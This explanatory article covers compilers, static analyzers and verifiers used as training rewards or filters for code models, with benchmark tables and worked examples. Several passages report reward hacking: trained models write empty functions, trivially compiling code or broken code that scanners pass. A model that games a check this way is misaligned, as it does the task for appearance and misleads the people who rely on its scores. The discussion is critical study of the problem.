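# Compilers, Static Analyzers and Memory-Safety Verifiers as Training Rewards for Code Models

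## What a generic safety check is and how it enters training

A code model is a language model that writes programs. After it has learned from existing text and code, developers usually train it further on programs it writes itself. An automatic procedure scores each program, and an update makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the *reward*. It often comes from unit tests, which are short scripts that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Unit tests measure *functional correctness*, which is whether a program does what its task asks, and someone has to write them for every task.

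A *generic safety check* automatically tests for a property that people want in almost any program, such as that the code compiles, that a scanner finds no known weakness in it, or that it never reads memory out of bounds. The check doesn't depend on the task, so developers can use the same one for a sorting routine and a payment server instead of writing a new one for each. They can turn its result into a reward, or keep the programs that pass as new training data. The drawback is that a program that does nothing passes most of these checks, because they don't test whether it performs its task.

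### The checks and their errors

Six kinds of tool do this work. In rough order of how much a pass guarantees, they are:

| Check | What it does | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Translates source code into a form a machine can run | The text is a legal program in its language |
| Type checker | Works out what kind of value each expression holds | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, as far as the types reveal |
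| Linter | Compares the code with a list of suspicious patterns | None of the listed patterns occurs |
| Taint analysis | Follows untrusted input through the program | The tool found no route from untrusted input to a dangerous operation |
| Bounded model checker | Searches all executions up to a fixed length for a violation | No execution up to that length violates the property |
| Deductive verifier | Builds a mathematical proof about the code | No execution of any length violates the property, given the stated assumptions |

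Type checkers, linters and taint analyzers are *static analyzers*, which look for defects in source code without running it. Bounded model checkers and deductive verifiers are *verifiers*, because they try to prove that violations cannot happen.

The order is only rough. In C++ or Rust the compiler checks types, while in Python this is done by separate tools such as MyPy. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a temperature converter that declares its input as text and then does arithmetic on it. Python accepts the file and crashes only when the function is called, but MyPy reports the mismatch beforehand. Linters report matters of taste as well as errors. Pylint, which supplies one of the rewards in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), reports undefined names and unreachable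 code, but also unused variables and poor style.

Taint analysis is the check closest to what people mean by security. Yao and colleagues built a detector for SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input inserts commands into a database query. The detector first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes values easy to trace. It marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks. It then follows the possible paths through the program and reports a vulnerability if one leads from a source to a sink without a safeguard.

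A bounded model checker, one kind of verifier, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, say ten, and translates the result into a formula that has a solution only if some input triggers a violation. Any solution a solver finds is a concrete failing input. If it finds none, the program is safe for ten rounds, but a memory error in the eleventh would go unreported. A deductive verifier removes this limit by proving that a statement stays true through every round of the loop, though a human or a model often has to supply the statement. The proof covers only the property someone wrote down, which may be generic, such as "no invalid memory access", or specific to a task, such as "returns the list in sorted order".

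A check is *sound* for a property if every program that passes has that property. A *false alarm* is a report of a defect that the program does not have. A *blind spot* is a class of real defects that the check does not report. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour for all programs, so every automatic tool must miss some defects, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer.

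A single rule can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. In *CWEVAL*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined a rule from CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, that looks for careless checks of whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Yao and colleagues say their detector favours soundness over precision, by which they mean catching more vulnerabilities at the risk of more false alarms. It still relies on heuristics to recognise safeguards, so it is not sound in the strict sense. A model trained with such checks can be denied reward for secure code and rewarded for insecure code.

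### One task, three functions

Take the task "look up a user by name in a database". Here are three answers in Python:

```python
# Parameterized query
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchone()

# Spliced query
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'").fetchone()

# Empty function
def find_user(db, name):
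    return None
```

The parameterized query sends the name to the database separately from the command, so the database treats it as data whatever it contains. The spliced query inserts the name into the command itself. This works for "alice", but `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the function returns a user whose name doesn't match the input. The empty function never queries the database.

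Suppose the unit tests look up two ordinary names that exist. The scores are then:

| Function | Compiler | Taint analyzer | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized query | pass | pass | pass |
| Spliced query | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Empty function | pass | pass | **fail** |

Only the unit tests reject the empty function. A linter might report its two unused arguments, but not its main fault, which is that it does nothing. A verifier would pass it because it makes no memory accesses that could be invalid. But the unit tests miss the spliced query unless one of them includes a user named O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the command.

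Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, put the same point in symbols. Let F mean that a program passes all functional tests and S that it passes all security tests. The useful outcome, J, is that F and S both hold for the same program. The *joint rate* is the share of outputs for which J holds. Of the three functions, only the parameterized query counts towards it.

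### How a score changes the model

In training, the model is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over programs given a prompt. It generates programs for a batch of tasks, the check scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make programs that scored higher than expected more likely and the rest less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each adjustment as the direction of parameter change that makes an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. The algorithm uses only that number from the check, so any tool that returns pass or fail can supply it.

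Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of two common algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO updates the model in several small steps on each batch of samples, and removes the incentive to make an output more likely once its probability has risen by, for instance, 20% since sampling. For language models, it usually needs a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward so that the update can use the difference between the predicted and actual reward.

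Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a value model. It samples several programs for the same task and compares their rewards. Under the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a program's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the three functions form one such group and the compiler is the reward, all of them score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The taint analyzer scores the spliced query 0 and the other two functions 1. The spliced query then gets an advantage of −1.41, while the parameterized query and the empty function get +0.71 each, so training reinforces the empty function as strongly as the safe, working one. With unit tests as the reward, both working functions get +0.71, including the injectable one, and the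 empty function gets −1.41.

Many training recipes add a restraint, the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model from before this training and β sets the price of moving away from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the reason: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it.

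Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a pass/fail reward alone does not distinguish between passing outputs, so a policy that always writes the same passing program scores as high as one that keeps all its variety. With the penalty, the best policy can be calculated exactly by multiplying the reference model's probabilities for passing programs by e^(1/β) and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes the spliced query 60% of the time, the parameterized query 35% and the empty function 5%, and the taint analyzer gives the reward. At β = 0.5 the shares become about 17%, 73% and 10%. As β shrinks towards zero, they approach 0%, 87.5% and 12.5%.

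The empty function's share has more than doubled, but it is still one-seventh of the parameterized query's share, as it was at the start. The ratio is unchanged because the penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among programs that pass. Without the penalty, a policy that writes only empty functions would get the maximum reward.

This protection is weaker in practice than in theory. Dymetman argues that a real network cannot match the ideal distribution exactly, and that a small β then tends to drive it towards a handful of passing outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage) rare only if the reference model seldom did it and the policy stays close to that model.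 According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recipes for training on automatically checkable rewards now omit the penalty. In early experiments that rewarded only code quality, Yao and colleagues ended up with a model that wrote empty code.

### Why developers want these signals

One reason to use generic checks is that they save work. Yao and colleagues argue that unit tests take a lot of work to write for each problem and cover only the cases their writer thought of, while one program analysis finds a broad range of defects with no work per task. The analysis also needs no reference solution. Where tests do exist, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution, which gives the most faithful signal of whether code works. Generic checks can therefore add something in two cases: when a task has no tests, and when ordinary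 tests do not measure the property of interest.

Security belongs to the second group, and a model that gets better at passing functional tests does not reliably pick it up along the way. The most direct evidence comes from Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, a benchmark whose current version includes models from 2026. It has 307 tasks, each a plain-language description with about six functional and six security tests. The systems run each program in an isolated container, and a language model judges from the code and a record of its execution whether an attack succeeded. A program counts only if it passes every test of the relevant kind. Some of the results, in percent:

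| System | Functional (Python) | Secure (Python) | Joint (Python) | Joint (C++) | Joint (JavaScript) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium setting | 38.6 | 34.5 | 14.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking on | 33.9 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 29.5 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Codex agent (GPT-5.4) | 46.7 | 50.7 | 24.3 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands agent (GPT-5.4) | 27.3 | 29.6 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
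| Claude Code agent (Opus 4.7) | 21.7 | 19.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Of GPT-5's Python programs, 38.6% worked, 34.5% were secure, and 14.8% were both, so fewer than four in ten working programs were also secure. If function and security were independent, about 13% would be both. For all six systems, the share of Python programs that were both was within about two percentage points of what independence would predict, so whether a program works is a weak indicator of whether it is secure.

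Patir and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models of different sizes. In Python, going from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters raised the functional rate from 8.4% to 31.1% and the joint rate from 0.4% to 8.3%, but almost three quarters of the largest model's working programs still failed a security test. Specialising a model for code raised the joint rate in some families and lowered it in others. Given five attempts at each task, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly the same share of tasks functionally, 44.6% and 44.0%, but produced a secure program for 53.6% and 36.9%.

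The absolute numbers are less reliable than the gap. The task descriptions don't specify the output format, and of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues inspected, 14 had the wrong format and only one was a computation error. The judge model was also least reliable on small sets of injection attacks. On two other benchmarks that score both properties, the smaller GPT-5 nano reached joint rates of 35.0% and 58.8%, compared with 10.2% here, though the shared models ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks. Agents usually do best when they have an existing project or tests to work from, and here they had neither. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, the newest models in the study, now have successors.

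Results from a separate leaderboard, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, suggest that vague tasks alone don't explain the gap, though the company sells security tools and has an interest in the result. In its April 2026 runs on real-world tasks, the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on function and 24.0% on security. The Codex agent with the same model scored 22 points lower on function but less than two points lower on security.

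## Filtering: training only on code that passes

The simplest way to train with a check is to sample programs from the model, discard those that fail, and train the model on the rest as if a person had written them. This method, called rejection sampling or filtered fine-tuning, needs no reward formula.

If the network could learn the filtered data perfectly, it would become the old model conditioned on passing. For any given task, failing programs would have probability zero, and the probability of every passing program would rise by the same factor, one divided by the old model's pass rate on that task.

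### A hundred programs through a filter

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and a static analyzer scans them, flagging only real flaws.

| Kind of program | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 20% | 50% |
| Correct, with a flaw the analyzer misses | 5% | 12.5% |
| Wrong, but free of flaws | 15% | 37.5% |
| Correct, but flagged | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong and flagged | 10% | 0% |

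Forty programs pass, so each kind of program that passes makes up 2.5 times its original share. The joint rate rises from 20% to 50%, and the share of programs with a real security flaw falls from 65% to 12.5%. But functional correctness drops from 75% to 62.5%, and the share of programs with undetected flaws rises from 5% to 12.5%.

Functional correctness drops because only a third of the correct programs pass (25 of 75), against 60% of the wrong ones (15 of 25). A filter improves functional correctness only when correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. A compiler meets this condition, since a program that doesn't compile can't be correct. A security analyzer may not, because a correct program that queries a database gives it something to flag, while a wrong one that never gets as far as the query does not.

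The filter does not make undetected flaws more common among programs that pass the analyzer. The rate was already one in eight with the old model. But the analyzer is now useless as a safeguard for this model, because it passes everything the model writes. A second round of filtering would do nothing for the same reason.

Filtering a pool of samples from many tasks also changes the mix of tasks. If 90 of 100 programs pass for a task about formatting dates, and 10 of 100 pass for a task about running shell commands, then nine-tenths of the new training data is about dates, and the model gets the fewest good examples for the task where it most needed them. Keeping the same number of passing programs per task corrects this, unless a task has none.

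### Reinforcement learning as a soft filter

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does much the same thing less abruptly. The earlier rule for pass/fail rewards, which multiplies the probability of each passing program by e^(1/β) and rescales, is a special case of a formula for the best policy under any reward r:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the task, y a program, π₀ the reference model and Z(x) whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, use this formula to rewrite the quantity that training maximizes. For each task it becomes

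β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.5, 83.1% of programs in the population above pass after training, 66.0% are correct and 10.4% have an undetected flaw. All three figures lie between the original model's and the filtered model's, and they approach the filtered model's as β shrinks towards zero. Repeating the training with the new model as the reference has the same effect as halving β, and would raise the pass rate to 97.3% but lower correctness to 63.1%.

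Like the filter, this doesn't change the relative odds of two passing programs. In the example, the ratio of correct and safe programs to programs with an undetected flaw stays at four to one after either kind of training. Deliberately changing those odds requires information that the check doesn't provide, such as a unit test or a better example to copy.

### Taking the passing code from elsewhere

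Filtering also can't teach a model to write code it never produces. If the model inserts user input directly into the text of every query it writes, no query passes and there is nothing to train on. Several projects on secure code have therefore added code from other sources and used the analyzer to confirm that it passes.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) draws its training examples from security fixes that programmers had already made. Its method, SafeCoder, starts from 145 million commits, which are recorded changes to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Searching the commit descriptions for keywords and dropping large edits left about 150,000 that looked like security fixes. SafeCoder then ran CodeQL on each project before and after the change, and kept the change only if CodeQL reported a given type of flaw before it but not after.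 CodeQL could analyze only about 25,000 of the candidates, typically because the others were missing libraries, so most candidates dropped out for reasons unrelated to security. CodeQL confirmed 1,211 fixes, and 465 remained after cleaning and trimming two over-represented flaw types.

Every fix yields a flawed and a repaired version of the same function, and GPT-4 writes an instruction that fits both. In one pair the function generates an encryption key, with 1,024 bits in the flawed version and 2,048 in the repaired one. The rest of the code is identical. SafeCoder marks the tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) that differ between versions, about 9% of a program on average, and trains only on those. The quantity it minimizes is

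−Σ log P(marked token, repaired version) − Σ log(1 − P(marked token, flawed version))

The first sum makes "2048" more likely and the second makes "1024" less likely. Plain filtering has no equivalent of the second sum because it discards the failures. In tests on StarCoder-1B, a small code model, the full method produced secure programs 92.1% of the time. That fell to 87.0% without the second sum, and to 79.9% when training covered all the tokens.

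Across six models, ordinary instruction tuning produced secure code 59% to 70% of the time, and adding SafeCoder raised this to between 89% and 93%. CodeQL also produced these scores, so any flaws it misses would go undetected in both the training data and the results. The gains were mostly limited to the types of flaw covered in training. On types that were missing from training, Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, two other models barely changed, and StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. The models seem to have learned particular repairs more than a general tendency to write secure code.

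In *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) generate fixes instead of searching for them. A language model writes code with a chosen type of flaw, and CodeQL confirms the flaw. GPT-4 then receives the code, CodeQL's report and a hint about the usual remedy, and writes a repair. If CodeQL finds no flaw in the repair, both versions go into the training set, which covers 11 types of flaw. Because many repairs needed an extra library, the trained model writes its imports before the rest of the program. Hajipour and colleagues report up to 85% fewer vulnerable programs than with the baseline methods.

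CodeQL never runs the repaired program, so a repair that removes the flaw by removing the feature would also pass. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a short critique of the field, that HexaCoder's developers acknowledge this risk.

*Secure-Instruct* (2025) uses a similar double check, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the flawed code. Many samples drop out because the model failed to produce the intended flaw or failed to fix it. This biases the remaining data towards flaws that the analyzer recognises and existing models can already repair.

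### Pairs instead of a pile

ProSec trains on the model's own output but keeps the failures. It generates coding tasks that are likely to provoke a particular flaw, collects the model's vulnerable answers, and has the same model fix them. An analyzer determines which answers count as vulnerable and which fixes count as clean. This produces *preference pairs*, each with a program to prefer and a program to avoid. ProSec also adds samples of the model's normal code to the preference data to limit the damage to the model's usefulness.

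The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning LLM in Secure Code Generation*, give its loss, which for a single pair is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred program, y⁻ the other one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the reweighting formula turned around. Solving that formula for the reward gives β log(π\*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the task, and the extra term cancels when two programs for the same task are compared. The expression in brackets is therefore the difference in reward that the current policy implies, and training widens it in favour of y⁺.

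If a developer randomly paired passing programs with failing ones from the 100 above, the preferred program would be wrong and the rejected one correct in 31% of pairs, while the opposite would be true in only 10%. Training on those pairs would teach the model to avoid working code. Pairing a flawed program with its own repair avoids this problem as long as the repair still works, but a security analyzer can't confirm that it does.

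Shaikhelislamov and colleagues also used an analyzer, Svace, but to select test tasks rather than training data. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DPO on ready-made pairs of correct and incorrect programs from a public dataset. From 16,534 programming tasks, they kept 376 on which Svace had flagged a model's first answer. The share of clean answers on these tasks rose from 69.4% to 75.8%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests, the model's score rose from 84.8% to 86.6%, or three more problems solved. Results varied by language, with the share of vulnerable code falling from 41.0% to 38.3% in C but rising from 36.4% to 42.6% in PHP. Because the training pairs contrasted correct code with incorrect code, the results provide little evidence about filtering for security.

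The same researchers also tried Svace without training, by sending its reports back to five other models for up to three rounds of corrections. Mistral-7B's clean rate rose from 78.1% to 100%, but it solved two fewer HumanEval problems. CodeLlama-7B also solved two fewer. The other three models improved on both measures.

### What happens to function

He and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder adds security with almost no loss of other abilities. SafeCoder mixes security pairs with ordinary instruction data, and the ordinary part is 5 or 12 times larger. The baseline was the same models trained on the same ordinary data alone. Compared with that baseline, HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points. On a second set of Python problems, four models hardly changed, one lost 2.7 points and one gained 5.6. The loss on everyday programming was therefore small,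 but everyday problems are not where a model trained for security would be expected to go wrong.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured whether code worked on the security tasks themselves. It compared SafeCoder and ProSec with the released versions of three models. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more thorough tests. The last three columns are averages over two security benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval. All figures are percentages.

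| Model | Training | HumanEval+ | Safe | Function on security tasks | Safe and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | none added | 26.0 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 20.0 |
| | SafeCoder | 34.9 | 50.0 | 30.9 | 17.2 |
| | ProSec | 26.0 | 46.5 | 20.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none added | 75.0 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| | SafeCoder | 54.3 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 19.5 |
| | ProSec | 68.8 | 43.1 | 23.5 | 13.1 |
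| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none added | 79.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| | SafeCoder | 62.1 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| | ProSec | 59.5 | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |

"Safe and working" gives partial credit to programs that are safe but only partly functional, so it is similar but not identical to the joint rate. Both it and function on the security tasks fell in all six comparisons.

With SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B's HumanEval+ score rose by almost nine points, but its function score on security tasks fell from 39.4% to 30.9%. A developer who checked only HumanEval+ would have concluded that the training had made the model a better programmer overall.

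The rise probably comes from SafeCoder's ordinary instruction data, which was good enough to improve CodeLlama. The same data may well have weakened the Qwen models, which started out far stronger, since the 3B model lost 20 points on HumanEval+ after SafeCoder training. This makes the two evaluations hard to combine. He and colleagues isolated the effect of the security pairs but tested whether code worked only on general problems. Wu and colleagues tested this on security tasks, but their baseline models were trained without the extra instruction data. The loss on security tasks is real, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from using an analyzer to select code.

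The safety column doesn't show that the results differed by benchmark. SafeCoder and ProSec raised every model's safety rate by 6 to 15 points on CyberSecEval but lowered it by 3 to 18 points on CWEval. CyberSecEval scans the code with a set of rules, whereas CWEval runs it. A program that crashes can pass a scan but fail a security test that needs it to run, so broken code may account for part of the difference.

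These numbers warrant some caution. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the code worked, though functionality also fell on CWEval, which does use tests. They also trained one of the ProSec models themselves and were presenting a competing method, which rewards code that a trained vulnerability detector classifies as safe.

### An audit of three methods

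In January 2026, the group that wrote the critique mentioned earlier reached a harsher verdict. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SafeCoder, SVEN and PromSec. Of these three methods, only SafeCoder uses an analyzer to filter training data.

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduces SVEN, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a *prefix*, a short series of vectors that the model processes before the prompt and that steers it towards secure code. He and Vechev selected about 1,600 training programs by hand from GitHub security fixes, and found that this worked better than using about 19 times as many pairs taken indiscriminately from the same sources. To keep the generated code functional, a KL term keeps the model's predictions with the prefix close to its original ones wherever the fix left the code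 unchanged. They used CodeQL only to evaluate the result. For a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%.

*PromSec* (2024) doesn't train the code model either. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, and an analyzer scans it for flaws. If it finds any, a separate network edits a graph of the program's structure to remove them. GPT-3.5 then writes a prompt that could have led to the edited program, and the cycle starts again from that prompt. It stops when the analyzer finds no flaws or after a set number of rounds.

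Tessa and colleagues ran all three on CodeSecEval, a collection of Python tasks whose unit tests check both that the program works and that the flaw in question is absent. Empty answers counted as failures. In percent of all expected outputs:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Secure according to GPT-4o | Passed the unit tests | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
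| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 46.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

CodeQL rated between 64.8% and 98.5% of the outputs secure, and the unit tests confirmed between 3.0% and 13.3%. Many of the outputs that CodeQL passed must have been broken. It flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60.0% didn't run correctly, so at least 58.5% were broken and not flagged. The same calculation gives at least 33% for SVEN and 28% for SafeCoder.

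One PromSec program was supposed to read data from a web request, but it mistakenly treated the request as a dictionary and crashed on the first call. CodeQL, Bandit (a security scanner for Python) and GPT-4o all rated it secure, since code that crashes before reaching the data has no injection flaw to find. Another PromSec program generated a sound 2,048-bit key, but it failed every test because it was a standalone script and the task required a function with a particular name. The tests scored this safe, nearly correct program the same as the one that crashed.

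The audit also reports "consensus" rates, defined as the share of programs that pass all three analyzers and the unit tests. The figures don't fit that definition, because the consensus rate can't be higher than the unit-test rate, yet it is 7.0% against 5.8% for SVEN, 10.2% against 3.0% for SafeCoder, and 15.5% against 13.3% for PromSec. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rate is within 0.1 percentage points of GPT-4o's, which suggests that the calculation left out the unit tests. The unit-test rates are safer to use.

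The audit also doesn't establish that the three methods caused the failures, because its joint results include no untreated models for comparison. The models were already weak. On HumanEval, the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen solved 14.0% of problems on the first try without SVEN and 11.7% with it, so the prefix didn't cause most of its failures. CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are also several generations behind current models, which write far less code that fails to run, so the audit's absolute rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

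Other evidence also supports the gap between scanner and test results, though. In the position paper, Tessa and colleagues cite results from another benchmark, CodeGuard+, on which 71.91% of SVEN's programs were secure but only 29.14% were both secure and correct. That drop is more than half, but much smaller than the one in the audit.

Another experiment in the audit avoids the need for the missing baseline by comparing PromSec's results on two wordings of the same input. Tessa and colleagues reworded the input's comments as informal questions, like a student's, and left the tasks and tests unchanged. The share of programs that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 4.8%, and the share that didn't run correctly rose from 60.0% to 76.0%. CodeQL's rating rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%.

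## Compilers and type checkers as rewards

In one early experiment, training with a compile reward produced a model whose programs compiled more often than before but solved fewer problems. This happened even though a compiler should be the safest of these checks to train on, because filtering by it never discards a correct program.

### The first designs

The models used in the 2022 and 2023 work are now outdated. They were small, and about half of the code they wrote didn't compile. However, the reward designs from that work still recur.

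Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, used the simplest compiler reward, which is +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that doesn't. Their system, CompCoder, used PPO to train a small model to complete the last 25 tokens of Python functions. Reinforcement learning alone raised the compile rate from 46.84% to 76.48%. CompCoder also trains a classifier to predict which of the model's own completions will compile, and uses it to pick the best of five candidates. Reinforcement learning and the classifier together raised the rate to 94.48%.

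Compiling is a weak test in Python, which checks little more than grammar before it runs a program, so a call to a function that doesn't exist still compiles. Wang and colleagues also point out that a string of blanks compiles. If the given part of a function is already legal, the model can pass by adding next to nothing. They warn that reinforcement learning is good at finding such outputs, so they added a KL penalty, set a minimum length for completions, and counted blank output as a failure.

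The precautions seem to have worked, since the completions' similarity to the original code barely changed (from 64.47 to 64.53 on a 100-point scale). But without unit tests, nobody knows how many of the newly compiling programs were correct.

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered a compile signal alone too sparse. Their system, PPOCoder, adds two scores between 0 and 1 that compare the program with a reference solution. One is the share of the reference's syntax tree (its nested structure of statements and expressions) that also appears in the generated program. The other is the matching share of the reference's data flow, the links that record which variable gets its value from which. Excluding the KL penalty, a blank program now earns at most 1 out of a possible 3.

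On the same kind of completion task, PPOCoder raised the compile rate of CodeT5, another small model, from 52.14% to 97.68%. The share of completions identical to the original barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wasn't just writing code that is easy to compile, which is a fair reading, but they again had no tests for the task. When they tried the reward terms separately on translation from Java to Python, the compile signal alone gave only a minor gain, and the comparison with the reference raised the compile rate further. That comparison needs a reference solution for every task, so a reward that includes it is no longer a generic check.

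### The four-level scale

Where tests do exist, PPOCoder uses a scale that comes from Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*:

| Reward | Outcome | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Compile error | The text is not a legal program |
| −0.6 | Runtime error | The program is legal but crashes on a test input, for example by reading past the end of a list |
| −0.3 | Failed test | The program runs to the end and gives a wrong answer |
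| +1 | All tests passed | The program is correct as far as the tests go |

Only the bottom level is a generic check, because the other three depend on test inputs. CodeRL also trains a second network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. It uses the critic's internal values to estimate how much each token contributed, so the model gets more than one number per program.

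Partial credit mattered because success was rare. On the first attempt, CodeRL's best model solved little more than 2% of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. With a plain pass/fail reward, most batches would have contained no correct programs to learn from.

The lower reward levels have the most influence on tasks the model can't yet solve, where their spacing has the side effect of favouring any code that runs without crashing. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard task. One doesn't compile, one crashes, one gives a wrong answer, and one is the empty function from the database example. The rewards are −1, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.57, −0.17, +0.87 and +0.87. The empty function ties for the highest advantage and scores above a genuine attempt that crashed. If the wrong answer had been right, the advantages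 would be −1.03, −0.50, +1.63 and, for the empty function, −0.10.

The phrase "compiler feedback" doesn't reliably indicate which kind of reward a paper uses. In *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it for the result of compiling a program and running its unit tests, which their tool does in eight languages.

### RLCF: a compiler and a judge of resemblance

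Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, wanted to do without tests and still avoid the empty program. Their method, RLCF, works on a collection of 75,000 Java programs:

1. The model sees a program up to some point inside a method and writes the rest of that method. The original ending serves as the reference.
2. RLCF compiles both versions. The reference always compiles, so in practice only the generated version can fail. Other static checks run as well, including one for unused variables.
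3. If the generated version fails, RLCF cuts it off at the first error and assigns −1 at that point. If the code calls an `append` method that the object doesn't have, for instance, the penalty falls on the call and what came before it. The text after it plays no part.
4. If both versions compile, a second model, the *discriminator*, scores how likely each one is to be the reference. The reward is the difference between the two scores, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1.

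The last part of the reward is a KL penalty. Jain and colleagues then tested the models on basic Java problems with three unit tests each. They compared the results with those from CodeRL's algorithm using only a compile reward, and from ordinary further training on the same Java code. The figures below are percentages for a single attempt. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of compiling programs that pass the tests.

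| Model | Added training | Compiles | Runs | Passes tests | Passes, if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350M) | none | 60.68 | 54.63 | 4.54 | 7.5 |
| | RLCF | 71.82 | 63.58 | 5.08 | 7.1 |
| | compile reward only | 72.39 | 62.33 | 3.62 | 5.0 |
| | ordinary Java training | 66.18 | 56.55 | 5.20 | 7.9 |
| CodeT5 (770M) | none | 56.44 | 48.85 | 4.17 | 7.4 |
| | RLCF | 62.68 | 54.09 | 6.32 | 10.1 |
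| | compile reward only | 61.65 | 50.72 | 4.15 | 6.7 |
| | ordinary Java training | 59.90 | 50.77 | 4.68 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | none | 44.42 | 39.35 | 1.88 | 4.2 |
| | RLCF | 53.10 | 44.58 | 2.03 | 3.8 |

With the compile reward alone, the models' compile rates came within about a point of those with RLCF. But CodeGen passed fewer tests than before training, and CodeT5 passed no more. The reweighting formula predicts a gain for both, because it assumes that training doesn't change the relative odds of programs that compile. In practice, training evidently shifted those odds towards programs that compile but fail the tests.

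In one example from Jain and colleagues, the task was to read three integers and print "bust" if they add up to 22 or more, and "win" otherwise. CodeT5 trained with the compiler but no discriminator wrote a nonsensical program that passed every static check. When trained with the discriminator but no compiler, it wrote a program close to the reference but with trivial errors.

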